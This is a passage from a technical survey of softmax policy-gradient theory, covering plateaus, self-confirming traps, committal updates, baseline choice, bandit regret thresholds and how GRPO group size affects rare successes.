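Making the better mode ten times rarer makes the plateau about ten times longer under the ordinary gradient, but adds fewer than five units of time under the natural gradient.

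### When a good option crowds out the best one

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that exact policy gradient eventually reaches the best policy if every option in every state has its own logit and training starts in every state with some probability. Their proof did not say how quickly. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, found the rate. For a single choice among several options, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the average reward after t steps falls short of the best by at most

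5/(c²t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has had so far.

The proof first shows that the length of the gradient is at least the best option's probability times the shortfall, so the update cannot vanish while the policy is short of the best. Each step also raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient. A shortfall of d therefore shrinks by at least c²d²/5 per step, and applying this repeatedly gives the bound. Mei and colleagues proved that c is greater than zero, so this setting has plateaus but no traps.

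However, c can become very small during training. In one example, three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the best option instead starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, training takes more than 7,000 steps.

The average reward at the slow start is only 0.149, so both good options gain. But each logit moves in proportion to its option's probability, and the second-best option's logit rises more than four times as fast. That option soon takes up nearly all the probability. Its lead over the best option keeps growing for a while, because the worst option's remaining probability keeps the average reward below 0.9. The best option's probability can stop falling only when it is large enough relative to the worst option's. The condition Mei and colleagues derive guarantees that it will not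 fall again once this ratio reaches four. By then the policy is on a long plateau, with a small p₀ and a difference in reward of only 0.1 between the two good options.

The average reward rises at every step of this run, even when the best option loses probability. In an example with five options, the policy stayed near a suboptimal corner for about 8 million steps. Adding an entropy bonus made convergence much faster. A uniform start would have avoided the problem, because the probability of the best of K options then never falls below its initial value of 1/K. The shortfall in average reward after t steps is then at most 5K²/t, which for five options is below 0.01 after 12,500 steps. This guarantee doesn't apply to a language model, because its starting probabilities come from earlier training.

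### Delays that multiply along a chain

Plateaus can become far longer when a task requires several decisions in a row. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a task with at most three actions per state, but training time still grows faster than exponentially with the planning horizon. The task discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

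The main states form a chain. In each one, the agent can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, continue for no immediate reward, or gamble. Gambling gives slightly less reward than stopping but has a small chance of moving the agent further along the chain. At the end of the chain, the right action earns about 1 and the wrong one about −1. The best policy always continues and earns about 1 in total.

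Training starts with equal probabilities, so the end of the chain is worth about zero on average. Continuing is therefore worse than stopping, and the exact gradient lowers the probability of continuing until the policy has learned the right actions further along. The longer this decline lasts at a state, the less likely continuing becomes there, and the longer that probability takes to recover.

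The size of the delay follows from the logits. After t steps of waiting, the logit for continuing has fallen to about −½ ln t. When the states further along improve, the gamble becomes better than stopping, and the logit for stopping also falls to about −½ ln t. Policy-gradient updates keep the sum of the logits at zero, so the gamble's logit must be about +ln t. The probability of continuing is then about t^(−1/2)/t = t^(−3/2). Since leaving a plateau takes time proportional to 1/p₀, the new delay is about t^(3/2).

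Each state's delay is thus roughly the 1.5 power of the delay two places further along. Ignoring constants, an initial delay of 10,000 steps becomes a million, then a billion, then about 30 trillion. For a suitable task with |S| states, Li and colleagues prove that bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where η is the learning rate and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants.

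Good initial coverage does not prevent this. In the example, training starts equally often in every state and the initial policy chooses every action with equal probability, so what each action earns under the current policy is fully known. But continuing has a low value until the policy behaves well later in the chain, and more coverage would only make the estimate of that value more accurate.

This is still a plateau, because the convergence theorem guarantees that training eventually succeeds. The natural gradient avoids the long delays. It needs at most on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the optimal value, regardless of the number of states. The lower bound is for a worst case with at least a constant times (1 − γ)^(−6) states. At γ = 0.96, that is about 244 million states times the constant. The lower bound rules out a general guarantee of fast training, but it gives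 no reason to think that ordinary tasks contain chains like this one.

### Prompts on which every answer earns the same

A language model trains on many prompts, and it can be on a plateau for some of them while it improves on others. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, found a way to identify such prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers to one prompt, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. The length of that prompt's exact gradient is then at most

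6 L J s^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and J is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. When s is close to zero, the gradient is too, even if the average reward is poor.

The actual gradient can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-mode model with p = 0.1%, Δ = 0.5 and a fixed reward for each mode, s is 0.016 and the bound is 0.38, but the gradient is 0.0005.

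The theorem covers policies that repeat one answer, but also policies that spread their probability over thousands of answers, if nearly all of those answers earn the same reward. Such a policy can have almost no gradient, so high entropy does not guarantee that a policy can learn. The same condition produces silent groups in GRPO, but the theorem concerns the exact average gradient, which drawing more samples would not increase.

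Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained a substantial number of prompts whose reward was low on average and barely varied. In two of them, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the initial variation in a prompt's reward correlated with how much that reward changed during reinforcement learning, with coefficients of 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised fine-tuning, the coefficients were 0.05 and 0.16.

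These correlations could reflect a failure to sample good answers, so Razin and colleagues ran further experiments in which they could calculate the exact gradient. They trained three small classifiers to spread their probability over several labels per example, then assigned each example one rewarded label. For some examples, this label was outside the original set. On those examples, the initial answers all earned a reward of −1, and reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient. Supervised training on the same labels succeeded quickly.

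They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/s², compared with ln(1/s) for supervised training. This agrees with the two-mode model, where s² is about p₀Δ², so the plateau lasts about Δ/s².

Raising the learning rate does not solve the problem when some prompts have much larger gradients than others, because it magnifies all of them. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all gave lower rewards, while supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. With 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual supervised steps, reinforcement learning still reached about 95% of the reward it reached after the full supervised stage. Even a brief supervised stage makes some better answers likely enough for the reward to vary.

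In the two-mode model with fixed rewards and an infinitely large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the logit difference rise at the rate √(p(1 − p)). Raising p from 0.1% to 50% then takes 63 units of time instead of 2,026. With finite groups, learning is this fast only if the groups contain both kinds of answer often enough.

A brief supervised stage before GRPO can also help. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, trained a model with about two billion parameters to click on the right part of a computer screen. GRPO improved accuracy on other benchmarks more when it started from an early supervised checkpoint than when it started from one taken after supervised training had levelled off. The best early start raised average accuracy on those benchmarks by 5.4 percentage points over the original model, with a loss of a few points on data like the training set.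 Greater variation in reward may explain the difference, but the two checkpoints also differ in other ways.

### When the value of a mode depends on its use

The convergence theorem requires a separate logit for every option in every state and rewards that do not change as the model learns. Neither condition holds when a network must use a limited internal representation for everything it does. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can then settle on the worse of two actions, even with exact returns and the best possible representation for the current data.

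Their smallest example has two actions, S and E, and three input features. After either action, two of the features are active, and the network must reproduce their values from a two-dimensional code. After S, the active pair is 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. After E, it is 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The code represents each feature as a direction in a plane. Features at right angles do not interfere, but a plane fits only two such directions, so some of the three must overlap. If two overlapping features are active together, they interfere, and the resulting errors reduce the reward.

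A policy that always chooses S never encounters features 1 and 2 together. The best code for its data gives both features the same direction, which carries no penalty as long as the policy keeps choosing S. After E, however, the two features interfere half the time, with an average penalty of 1. Suppose the base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E. With this code, S earns 0 and E earns −0.5. If the network adapted to E instead, features 2 and 3 would share a direction and E would earn 0.5.

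Let p be the probability of E, δ its advantage in base reward, and D(p) its extra error compared with S when the code is optimal for that p. Under the natural gradient, the policy follows

p′ = p(1 − p)[δ − D(p)],

where p′ is the rate at which p changes. This is the two-mode model with a varying Δ, as in the earlier practice example. The extra error D(p) is 1 until p reaches 0.38, then falls, and is −1 from p = 0.62 onwards. With δ = 0.5, the sign of the update changes at p = 0.436. A policy that starts by choosing E 40% of the time therefore ends up always choosing S, while one that starts at 50% ends up always choosing E. Ordinary policy gradient has the same threshold.

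If the code stays optimal as p changes, the slope of the average return is exactly δ − D(p), because a small adjustment to an optimal code has no first-order effect on the error. Every update therefore raises the return in both cases. The return is lowest at the threshold, at −0.20, and rises to 0 on one side and 0.5 on the other. A run that starts just below the threshold improves all the way to the worse policy, and its reward curve looks like that of successful training. To escape afterwards, noise would have to carry the policy back across the threshold, where the return is 0.20 lower.

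Shi and colleagues prove that the trap remains even if the policy must choose E with some minimum probability, as long as that minimum is below 38%, because the best code still gives features 1 and 2 the same direction. The trap also remains when the code and the policy learn at the same time. In this type of model, it can exist only if there are more features than dimensions.

Replaying stored data from E can remove the trap by making errors on E matter more when the network fits its code. Shi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this. In the example, their condition is met when E gets more than 87.5% of the training weight, but the flow equation shows that anything above 43.6% is enough. Replay protects the representation even if the policy rarely chooses E.

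Shi and colleagues also tested neural networks trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that uses sampled updates. With a two-dimensional code, all 100 runs that started with a high probability of E ended up favouring it, but only 4 of the 100 that started with a low probability did. With a 64-dimensional code, every run ended up favouring E, whichever probability it started with. Both the starting policy and the capacity mattered as predicted, which supports the proposed cause. The four exceptions may have escaped the trap or avoided it early on.

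Evidence from longer tasks is less specific. In a four-stage version, temporary access to later stages improved the return in all 20 pairs of runs, even when the researchers froze the part of the network that produces the code, so the gain did not require relearning the code. Similar interventions helped on several public benchmarks, but Shi and colleagues note that these gains do not show that overlapping features were the cause.

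### Why simple policies may come first

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, offers another reason why training may pass through poor policies. It measures how much of the parameter space produces nearly the same performance. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by replacing prediction error with regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return.

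Their idealised learner does not follow a gradient. After n episodes, it assigns each parameter setting a weight proportional to exp(−nG), where G is the estimated regret, multiplied by a prior weight. The total weight of a region around a policy depends mainly on

nG + λ ln n,

and a lower value means more weight. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent parameters shrinks as the tolerance for extra regret gets smaller. A simple policy in this sense has a low λ, because many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well.

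With little data, a simple policy can outweigh a better but more complex one. The better policy becomes preferred after n episodes, when n/ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If its λ is 10 higher and its regret is 0.01 lower, this happens after about 9,100 episodes. The simple policy's early advantage does not require a barrier or a small gradient.

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary policy-gradient training shows a similar pattern. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random position in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally to go directly to the cheese.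 At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose.

The rise in λ is more informative than the plateau and sudden improvement, because the two-mode model produces those without any difference in complexity. But the experiment does not show that complexity caused the delays. Elliott and colleagues say that the relationship between their idealised learner and stochastic gradient descent remains unproved. Their theorem also assumes that an optimal policy almost always receives the optimal return. The abstention example violates this assumption, since even its best policy gets 20% of its answers wrong.

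### The missing link to sampled training

None of these results predicts how quickly sampled training of a large model will leave a poor mode. An exact gradient includes every possible answer at every step, however unlikely, whereas a sampled gradient includes a rare answer only when it is drawn. Its effect then depends on the baseline, the other answers in the batch and the size of the update.

Because the prompts share parameters, training on easier ones may make careful work more likely on a prompt where the model almost never attempts it, which would shorten the plateau. It could also reinforce abstention on that prompt. A calculation for one prompt alone cannot show which effect is larger.

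## Proofs for sampled updates: when noise frees a policy and when it locks it in

Theorists have studied sampled updates mainly in bandits, which are problems with a single decision, a fixed list of actions and a fixed reward distribution for each action. The two-mode model with a constant Δ is a bandit with two actions.

### Noise that fades as the policy commits

Kramers' formula assumes that the noise has constant strength throughout an escape, which is not true in the two-mode model. Suppose the algorithm draws one answer per step and uses the abstention reward as the baseline. An abstention then has zero advantage and leaves v unchanged. A working answer appears with probability p and changes v by η(1 − p) times its advantage, where η is the learning rate. This advantage has mean Δ and mean square s². Near p = 0, one step therefore changes v by ηpΔ on average, with variance η²ps².

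Both the drift and the variance are proportional to p, so the noise shrinks as the policy abstains more often. With a different baseline, abstentions would also change v, but the variance they add is proportional to p² and hardly matters when p is small.

A heuristic argument shows what this does to escape times. It isn't a proof, because it treats the jumps in v as small and ignores the factor 1 − p. Measure time on a clock that advances by p at each step, so that it counts the expected number of working answers. On this clock, v has a constant drift ηΔ and a constant variance η²s². For such a motion, the chance that v ever falls a further distance x below its starting point is

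exp(−2Δx/(ηs²)).

A fall of x divides p by about eˣ, and the clock then runs eˣ times slower. Deep falls are exponentially rare, but they also last exponentially long. Averaging over them gives a mean escape time from p₀ of about

1 / [p₀η(Δ − ηs²/2)] steps,

which is finite only if η is below 2Δ/s². For a very small η, this is the length of the plateau under exact gradients.

In the abstention example, with Δ = 0.3 and 80% accuracy, s² is 0.73 and the limit on η is 0.82. At η = 0.1, noise lengthens the mean escape time by only 14%, and the chance that p ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is far below one in a million. At η = 1, that chance is about 15%, and the mean escape time is infinite, although every run escapes eventually. The small-jump approximation is rough at such large learning rates. Using the actual jumps (0.7η for a right answer and −1.3η for a wrong one) lowers the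 limit to about 0.74.

In a trap, by contrast, noise can help a policy escape. Suppose the model is only 60% accurate, so that working earns 0.1 less than abstaining, as it did before practice in the earlier example. The drift of v is now downward, and only lucky answers can raise p. By the same calculation, the chance that p ever rises tenfold is about 1% at η = 0.1 and about 40% at η = 0.5. Runs without this luck keep sinking, and some never escape however long training continues, whereas Kramers' particle always escapes eventually. A higher learning rate can therefore free a policy from a trap, but it can also strand one that started on a plateau.

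### Updates that commit too quickly

The natural policy gradient shortens plateaus dramatically when gradients are exact. With sampled gradients, it can lock the policy into the worse action for good. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved this for two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the probability of the better action, α the step size and b the baseline, one draw changes v by

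α(1 − b)/p after the better action, and αb/(1 − p) after the worse one.

With b = −1, the worse action has an advantage of +1, so each time the policy draws it, v falls by at least α and the better action becomes less likely. If p starts at 1% and α is 0.1, then after t such draws in a row, p is at most about 0.01 × e^(−0.1t). These probabilities add up to only about 0.1 over an unlimited run, so the policy has roughly a 90% chance of never drawing the better action.

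Plain policy gradient with the same baseline also makes the worse action more likely when the policy draws it, but v falls by only αp. The steps get smaller as p shrinks, so p declines roughly as 1/(100 + 0.1t). The chance that the policy has never drawn the better action falls to 0.1% after 1,000 steps and keeps falling towards zero.

Chung and colleagues simulated the natural gradient on 100 copies of the two-action problem for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share that settled on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They used the term "committal behaviour" for this tendency to become deterministic after a few samples.

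Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea into a number. Imagine that the algorithm draws the same action a at every step. If πₜ(a) is that action's probability after t steps, the committal rate is

κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : lim sup t^α [1 − πₜ(a)] < ∞},

where α is now an exponent. Roughly, the probability left for all other actions shrinks as 1/t^κ. Plain policy gradient has a committal rate of 1 when rewards are positive. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because the remaining probability shrinks exponentially.

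The boundary at 1 comes from adding up the chances of drawing another action at each step t. If these chances fall as 1/t, their sum is infinite and another action is certain to appear. If they fall as 1/t^1.1, the sum is finite and there is a positive chance that no other action ever appears. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action that it might draw. A low committal rate is not enough, because an algorithm that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

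The theory also implies a trade-off between speed and reliability. An algorithm that can tell good actions from bad ones only by sampling them will usually commit to good and bad actions at the same rate. Under a mild further condition, if such an algorithm has any chance of converging faster than 1/t, it is not certain to reach the best action. One remedy is to run a fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. With the 22% failure rate above, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.05%.

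Mei and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why PPO and similar algorithms give different results with different seeds. The explanation is plausible, but their theorems assume noise-free rewards and cover the natural gradient rather than PPO. PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy, and they leave the effect of such limits open.

### Baselines that change the end point

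Chung and colleagues showed that two baselines can give updates with the same average and the same variance but lead to different policies. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, which is why textbooks usually present it as a way to reduce variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give the same variance.

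In the two-action problem with p = 1%, the minimum-variance baseline is 0.99. The table shows how much one draw changes v, in units of the step size, when the baseline is 1.5 below or 1.5 above that value.

| Baseline | After the worse action (99% of draws) | After the better action (1% of draws) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.51 | −0.5 | +151 | 1 | 15 |
| 2.49 | +2.5 | −149 | 1 | 15 |

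With the lower baseline, almost every step makes the policy worse, and the average change is positive only because of a rare, enormous correction. The policy may drift so far that the correction never comes. Chung and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability whenever the baseline is more than 1 below its minimum-variance value. If the baseline is within 1 of that value, the policy converges to the better action. If it is more than 1 above, they could prove only that v eventually exceeds any given level, so v might still fall back afterwards.

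With three actions, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and started the natural gradient with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, respectively. Some of the 15 runs with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the second-best action. This baseline can be below 0.7, in which case drawing the second-best action makes that action more likely. All 15 runs with a baseline 0.5 higher found the best action, despite the greater variance. Chung and colleagues also proved that a policy converges to the best action if a separate sampling rule keeps drawing every action often enough, because the policy can then still learn from the other actions after a bad update.

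A more common choice is the value baseline, the policy's current average reward. Actions that earn less than this average lose probability when the policy draws them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with the value baseline, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best action with probability one, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/t. The baseline works by making the updates less committal rather than by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

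If rewards have no noise, every update with the value baseline raises the average reward. Noisy rewards are harder to handle, because a good action sometimes earns a bad reward. In the abstention example at p = 1%, a single wrong answer has an advantage of −1.3, which the natural gradient divides by 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, v falls by 13 and p drops to about 2 in 100 million. The learning rate in the convergence theorem prevents such jumps because it scales with the probability of the drawn action and with the gap between that action's true mean reward and the policy's average. That gap is not available to a real algorithm. The theorem also does not cover GRPO, because GRPO's group mean is only an estimate of the value baseline.

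### Why plain policy gradient gets out

Plain policy gradient does not need these precautions in a bandit. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that the policy converges to the best action with probability one if the learning rate is constant and small enough. The learning rate need not shrink over time to control the noise, as it did in earlier proofs, because the variance of the update shrinks along with the gradient as the policy nears any single action. Mei and colleagues also showed that no action's probability falls faster than about 1/t, so the policy tries every action infinitely often.

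*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same mean reward. For two actions, the main idea is to show by contradiction that the better action keeps appearing. Suppose it stops appearing after some step. Its probabilities p over the remaining steps must then have a finite sum, because otherwise it would be certain to appear again. But each draw of the worse action moves v by at most a constant times p, so v can move only a finite distance in total. This means p cannot approach zero, so its sum is infinite, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that the sum is finite.

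If both actions keep being sampled, the accumulated drift in v eventually outgrows the accumulated noise, and the policy converges to the better action. This last step requires the same action to remain better throughout. In the practice example, where working is worth less than abstaining at low p, the policy would still try working infinitely often, but it could settle on abstaining.

The proof does not show how long convergence takes. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four actions that have mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. There were ten runs of a million steps at each of four learning rates. All runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one run was still far from the best reward at the end, and another recovered after a long period with almost no progress. At 1,000, three runs were still far from the best reward at the end. Successful runs ended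 closer to the optimum at high learning rates than at low ones, so their average quality would be a misleading measure of the risk.

### Certain escape and usable budgets

Bandit theorists measure slow learning by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. A run that stays with the worse of two actions loses Δ at every step, so its regret grows linearly. No algorithm can do much better than logarithmic regret on all problems.

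Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found a sharp threshold at a learning rate of η = Δ for two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. If η is slightly below Δ, average regret grows logarithmically on every such problem. If η is even slightly above Δ, average regret over T steps grows on some problems at least as fast as about T^(1 − Δ/η), which is √T when η = 2Δ.

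The threshold agrees with the heuristic. Baudry and colleagues give each action its own logit, and an update moves the two logits in opposite directions, so v changes twice as much as in the two-mode model. This halves the heuristic limit from 2Δ/s² to Δ/s², and s² is at most 1 for these rewards. Baudry and colleagues also prove that smaller rewards allow a higher learning rate, in proportion to 1/s².

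They prove the lower bound by analyzing an unlucky run, in which the better action earns bad rewards in its first few draws and its probability falls below 1/(2T). The policy then has a better than even chance of never drawing that action again in the remaining steps. Only on the order of log T bad draws are needed, so such runs are common enough to dominate average regret when η is large.

Their experiment can also test the heuristic's description of waiting times. A run stays stuck for t steps only if p falls to about 1/t, and the chance of this shrinks as a power of t. In this bandit it shrinks as t^(−Δ/η), so each doubling of training time should multiply the share of stuck runs by 2^(−Δ/η). Baudry and colleagues ran 10,000 copies with Δ = 0.1 at each of four learning rates and counted those with higher regret than choosing at random.

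| Learning rate | Failed at 5,000 steps | At 10,000 | At 20,000 | Last doubling, measured | Predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% | × 0.30 | × 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% | × 0.67 | × 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% | × 0.88 | × 0.87 |

The agreement is close, given that the count is based on accumulated regret rather than the policy's final state. A constant escape rate fits less well. At a learning rate of 0.2, the fall from 7.6% to 5.4% in 5,000 steps would imply 2.7% after another 10,000, but the measured figure was 3.6%. The longer a run has been stuck, the less likely it is to escape in the next thousand steps.

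A guarantee that a policy escapes with probability one can therefore be of little practical use. At a learning rate of 0.5, halving the share of failed runs takes about 32 times as much training. By the same rule, reducing it from 15.5% to 5% would take nearly 6 million steps. In almost every run, regret eventually grows only logarithmically, but the average regret over runs can still grow as a power of T because a few runs stay stuck for a very long time.

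Baudry and colleagues showed that the learning rate can be set without knowing Δ. With two actions, a rate of √(log T/T), where T is the planned length of training, keeps average regret to about √(T log T). When Δ is large, learning is slower than it would be with a rate tuned to Δ.

### More than two actions

With more than two actions, noise can create a bad starting point even when training begins with equal probabilities. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous motion with the same drift and variance as the sampled updates. He believes it approximates them well but has not proved it. For two actions with unit-variance rewards, he obtained logarithmic regret for learning rates below Δ, as Baudry and colleagues had. One of his proofs for more than two actions uses a change of clock much like the one in the heuristic.

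His counterexample has a best action, a second one that is almost as good, and many bad ones. The two good actions both gain probability at the expense of the bad ones. Whichever good action is ahead tends to extend its lead, as in the earlier three-option example, but here chance decides which one gets ahead. By the time the bad actions have nearly disappeared, one good action has almost all the probability. If it is the second-best, the policy faces a two-action problem in which the best action starts with very little probability. With exact gradients, a uniform start would have prevented this.

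Lattimore proved that regret in this example grows linearly with the planned training length n unless the learning rate η is at most of order Δ². With Δ = 0.01, that is a hundred times stricter than a limit of order Δ. If η is below Δ²/(8 log(2n²)), the number of steps lost is at most of order log(n)/η.

Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, seem at first to contradict him. For the same continuous motion with K actions, they proved logarithmic regret at any learning rate below 2Δ/(Ks²), where s² is the largest reward variance and Δ the smallest gap. This matches a threshold that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. They also proved that the motion converges to the best action at any constant learning rate if no mean rewards are tied. They warned that this convergence does not imply logarithmic regret, because of rare paths.

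The two results are compatible because the bound of Jia and Ouyang includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the number of actions in Lattimore's example grows with the length of training. The constant can be enormous even for a modest problem. With ten actions of unit variance, where the second-best earns 0.1 less than the best and the other eight earn 1 less, it is about 370 trillion at half the permitted learning rate. Regret cannot exceed 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than 370 trillion steps. Actual regret may be far lower than the bound.

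Simulations give a better idea of the risk over a realistic number of steps. Baudry and colleagues ran a similar ten-action problem 10,000 times for 20,000 steps at each of five learning rates. The final regrets formed two clusters, one for runs that had found the best action and one for runs that had hardly tried it. The second cluster grew with the learning rate and contained 30% of runs at the highest rate, 5Δ.

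Some proofs in this area are still being revised. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small problem in the 2023 argument for logarithmic regret. The corrected bound is probably a power of the logarithm. The proof of convergence at any constant learning rate is separate.

Nearly all these theorems concern bandits, and the few extensions to longer tasks assume a small number of states with separate logits for each. The thresholds therefore can't be compared directly with the learning rate of a language model, whose weights are shared by many prompts. Averaging over B independent answers per step would also reduce the noise and so raise the heuristic's limit on the learning rate B-fold.

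### Large deviations and heavy-tailed policies

Freidlin–Wentzell theory belongs to a wider field, large-deviation theory, which calculates how quickly the probabilities of unusual outcomes shrink. Jongeneel, Kuhn and Li (2023), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Policy Gradient Algorithms*, applied it to softmax policy gradient with an entropy term. They bounded the chance that the policy is still at least δ short of the optimum after t steps by roughly

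exp(1 − tδ/K),

where K is a constant that depends on the problem. Once t is large, doubling the number of steps approximately squares this chance.

This is much faster than the power laws for stuck bandit runs, but the assumptions are much stronger. The proof assumes that training starts close to the optimum, the learning rate falls as 1/t, and the noise has tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The bound also requires that no action's probability gets close to zero, which Jongeneel and colleagues can guarantee only with high probability. The result describes how reliably a policy settles once it is near the optimum, so it gives no escape time from a degenerate mode.

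In continuous control, where an action is a number such as the force on a car, a policy might also escape a degenerate mode by sometimes trying very distant actions. The usual policy draws actions from a bell curve around a learned centre. Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, replaced the bell curve with distributions that have heavier tails. A Cauchy distribution, one of these, gives an action more than five scale units from its centre about 13% of the time, while a bell curve gives one more than five standard deviations away about 6 times in 10 million draws.

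Bedi and colleagues give the example of a car in a valley between two hills. One hill has a goal worth 10, and the other, higher hill has a goal worth 500. A policy that explores little can settle on the smaller reward. They modelled training with a heavy-tailed policy as a Lévy process, a random motion with occasional long jumps. The time to leave a local optimum then grows as a power of its width, whereas with light tails it grows exponentially. Doubling the width multiplies the escape time by a fixed factor with heavy tails but roughly squares it with light tails. In their experiments, heavy-tailed policies also learned faster on problems where immediate and long-term rewards conflict.

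The theoretical result depends heavily on the Lévy model. Bedi and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that the gradient of the log-probability has a finite mean square. A single gradient estimate therefore has finite variance, whereas the jumps of a heavy-tailed Lévy process have infinite variance. For the Cauchy policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the centre is even bounded, so a very distant action does not by itself produce a very large update. Such policies may learn faster mainly because they find the larger reward sooner. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, which has no equivalent of a distant action, so neither explanation applies to it directly.

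## Group size: calculations and measurements

GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so the group size G affects how often a group contains a rare good answer and how strongly that answer influences the update. We can calculate both effects exactly when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. A group is silent if its answers are all right or all wrong, which happens with probability

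p^G + (1 − p)^G.

At p = 5%, about 66% of groups of eight are silent, but only 4% of groups of 64. At p = 0.1%, even groups of 64 are silent 94% of the time.

### What one rare success does

Suppose exactly one of the G answers is correct. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the correct answer has an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

If exactly one answer in a group of G is correct, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/√(G − 1).

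GRPO then averages over the group. In a model with a single logit v, where p = σ(v), Bay and Yearick show that a group with k correct answers raises v by √(k(G − k))/G times the learning rate. A single success therefore raises v by 0.33 in a group of eight and by 0.12 in a group of 64. The push is smaller in the larger group, but a success appears there about eight times as often. For small p, the average push per group is

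Gp × √(G − 1)/G = p√(G − 1).

Increasing the group size G from 8 to 64 answers per prompt triples the average push per step but requires eight times as many answers. The push per sampled answer falls roughly as 1/√G.

The gain from a larger group comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but skips the division, has an average push of p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G). Increasing the group size G from 8 to 64 raises this push by only 12.5%, so in Dr. GRPO a larger group mainly averages out noise.

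### The change near p = 1/G

The formula p√(G − 1) for the average push holds while most groups contain at most one success, which requires p to be well below 1/G. When p is well above 1/G, a typical group contains several successes and its standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The average push then approaches the same value and hardly depends on G. The two expressions are about equal near p = 1/G, where the actual average push is about three-quarters of its large-group value.

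Bay and Yearick give an approximate law for the surviving share:

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)).

The correction arises because the square root curves downward, so random variation in a group's success rate lowers its average. The law is accurate only when p is well above 1/G. At p = 5% and G = 8, it predicts 67% of the large-group push, while the exact sum over all possible groups gives 54%. By the exact sum, reaching 95% takes 11 answers for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 36 for one with a 10% rate.

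| Success rate | Silent, G = 8 | Silent, G = 64 | Push surviving, G = 8 | Push surviving, G = 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1% | almost 0% | 93% | 99% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 26% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 8% | 25% |

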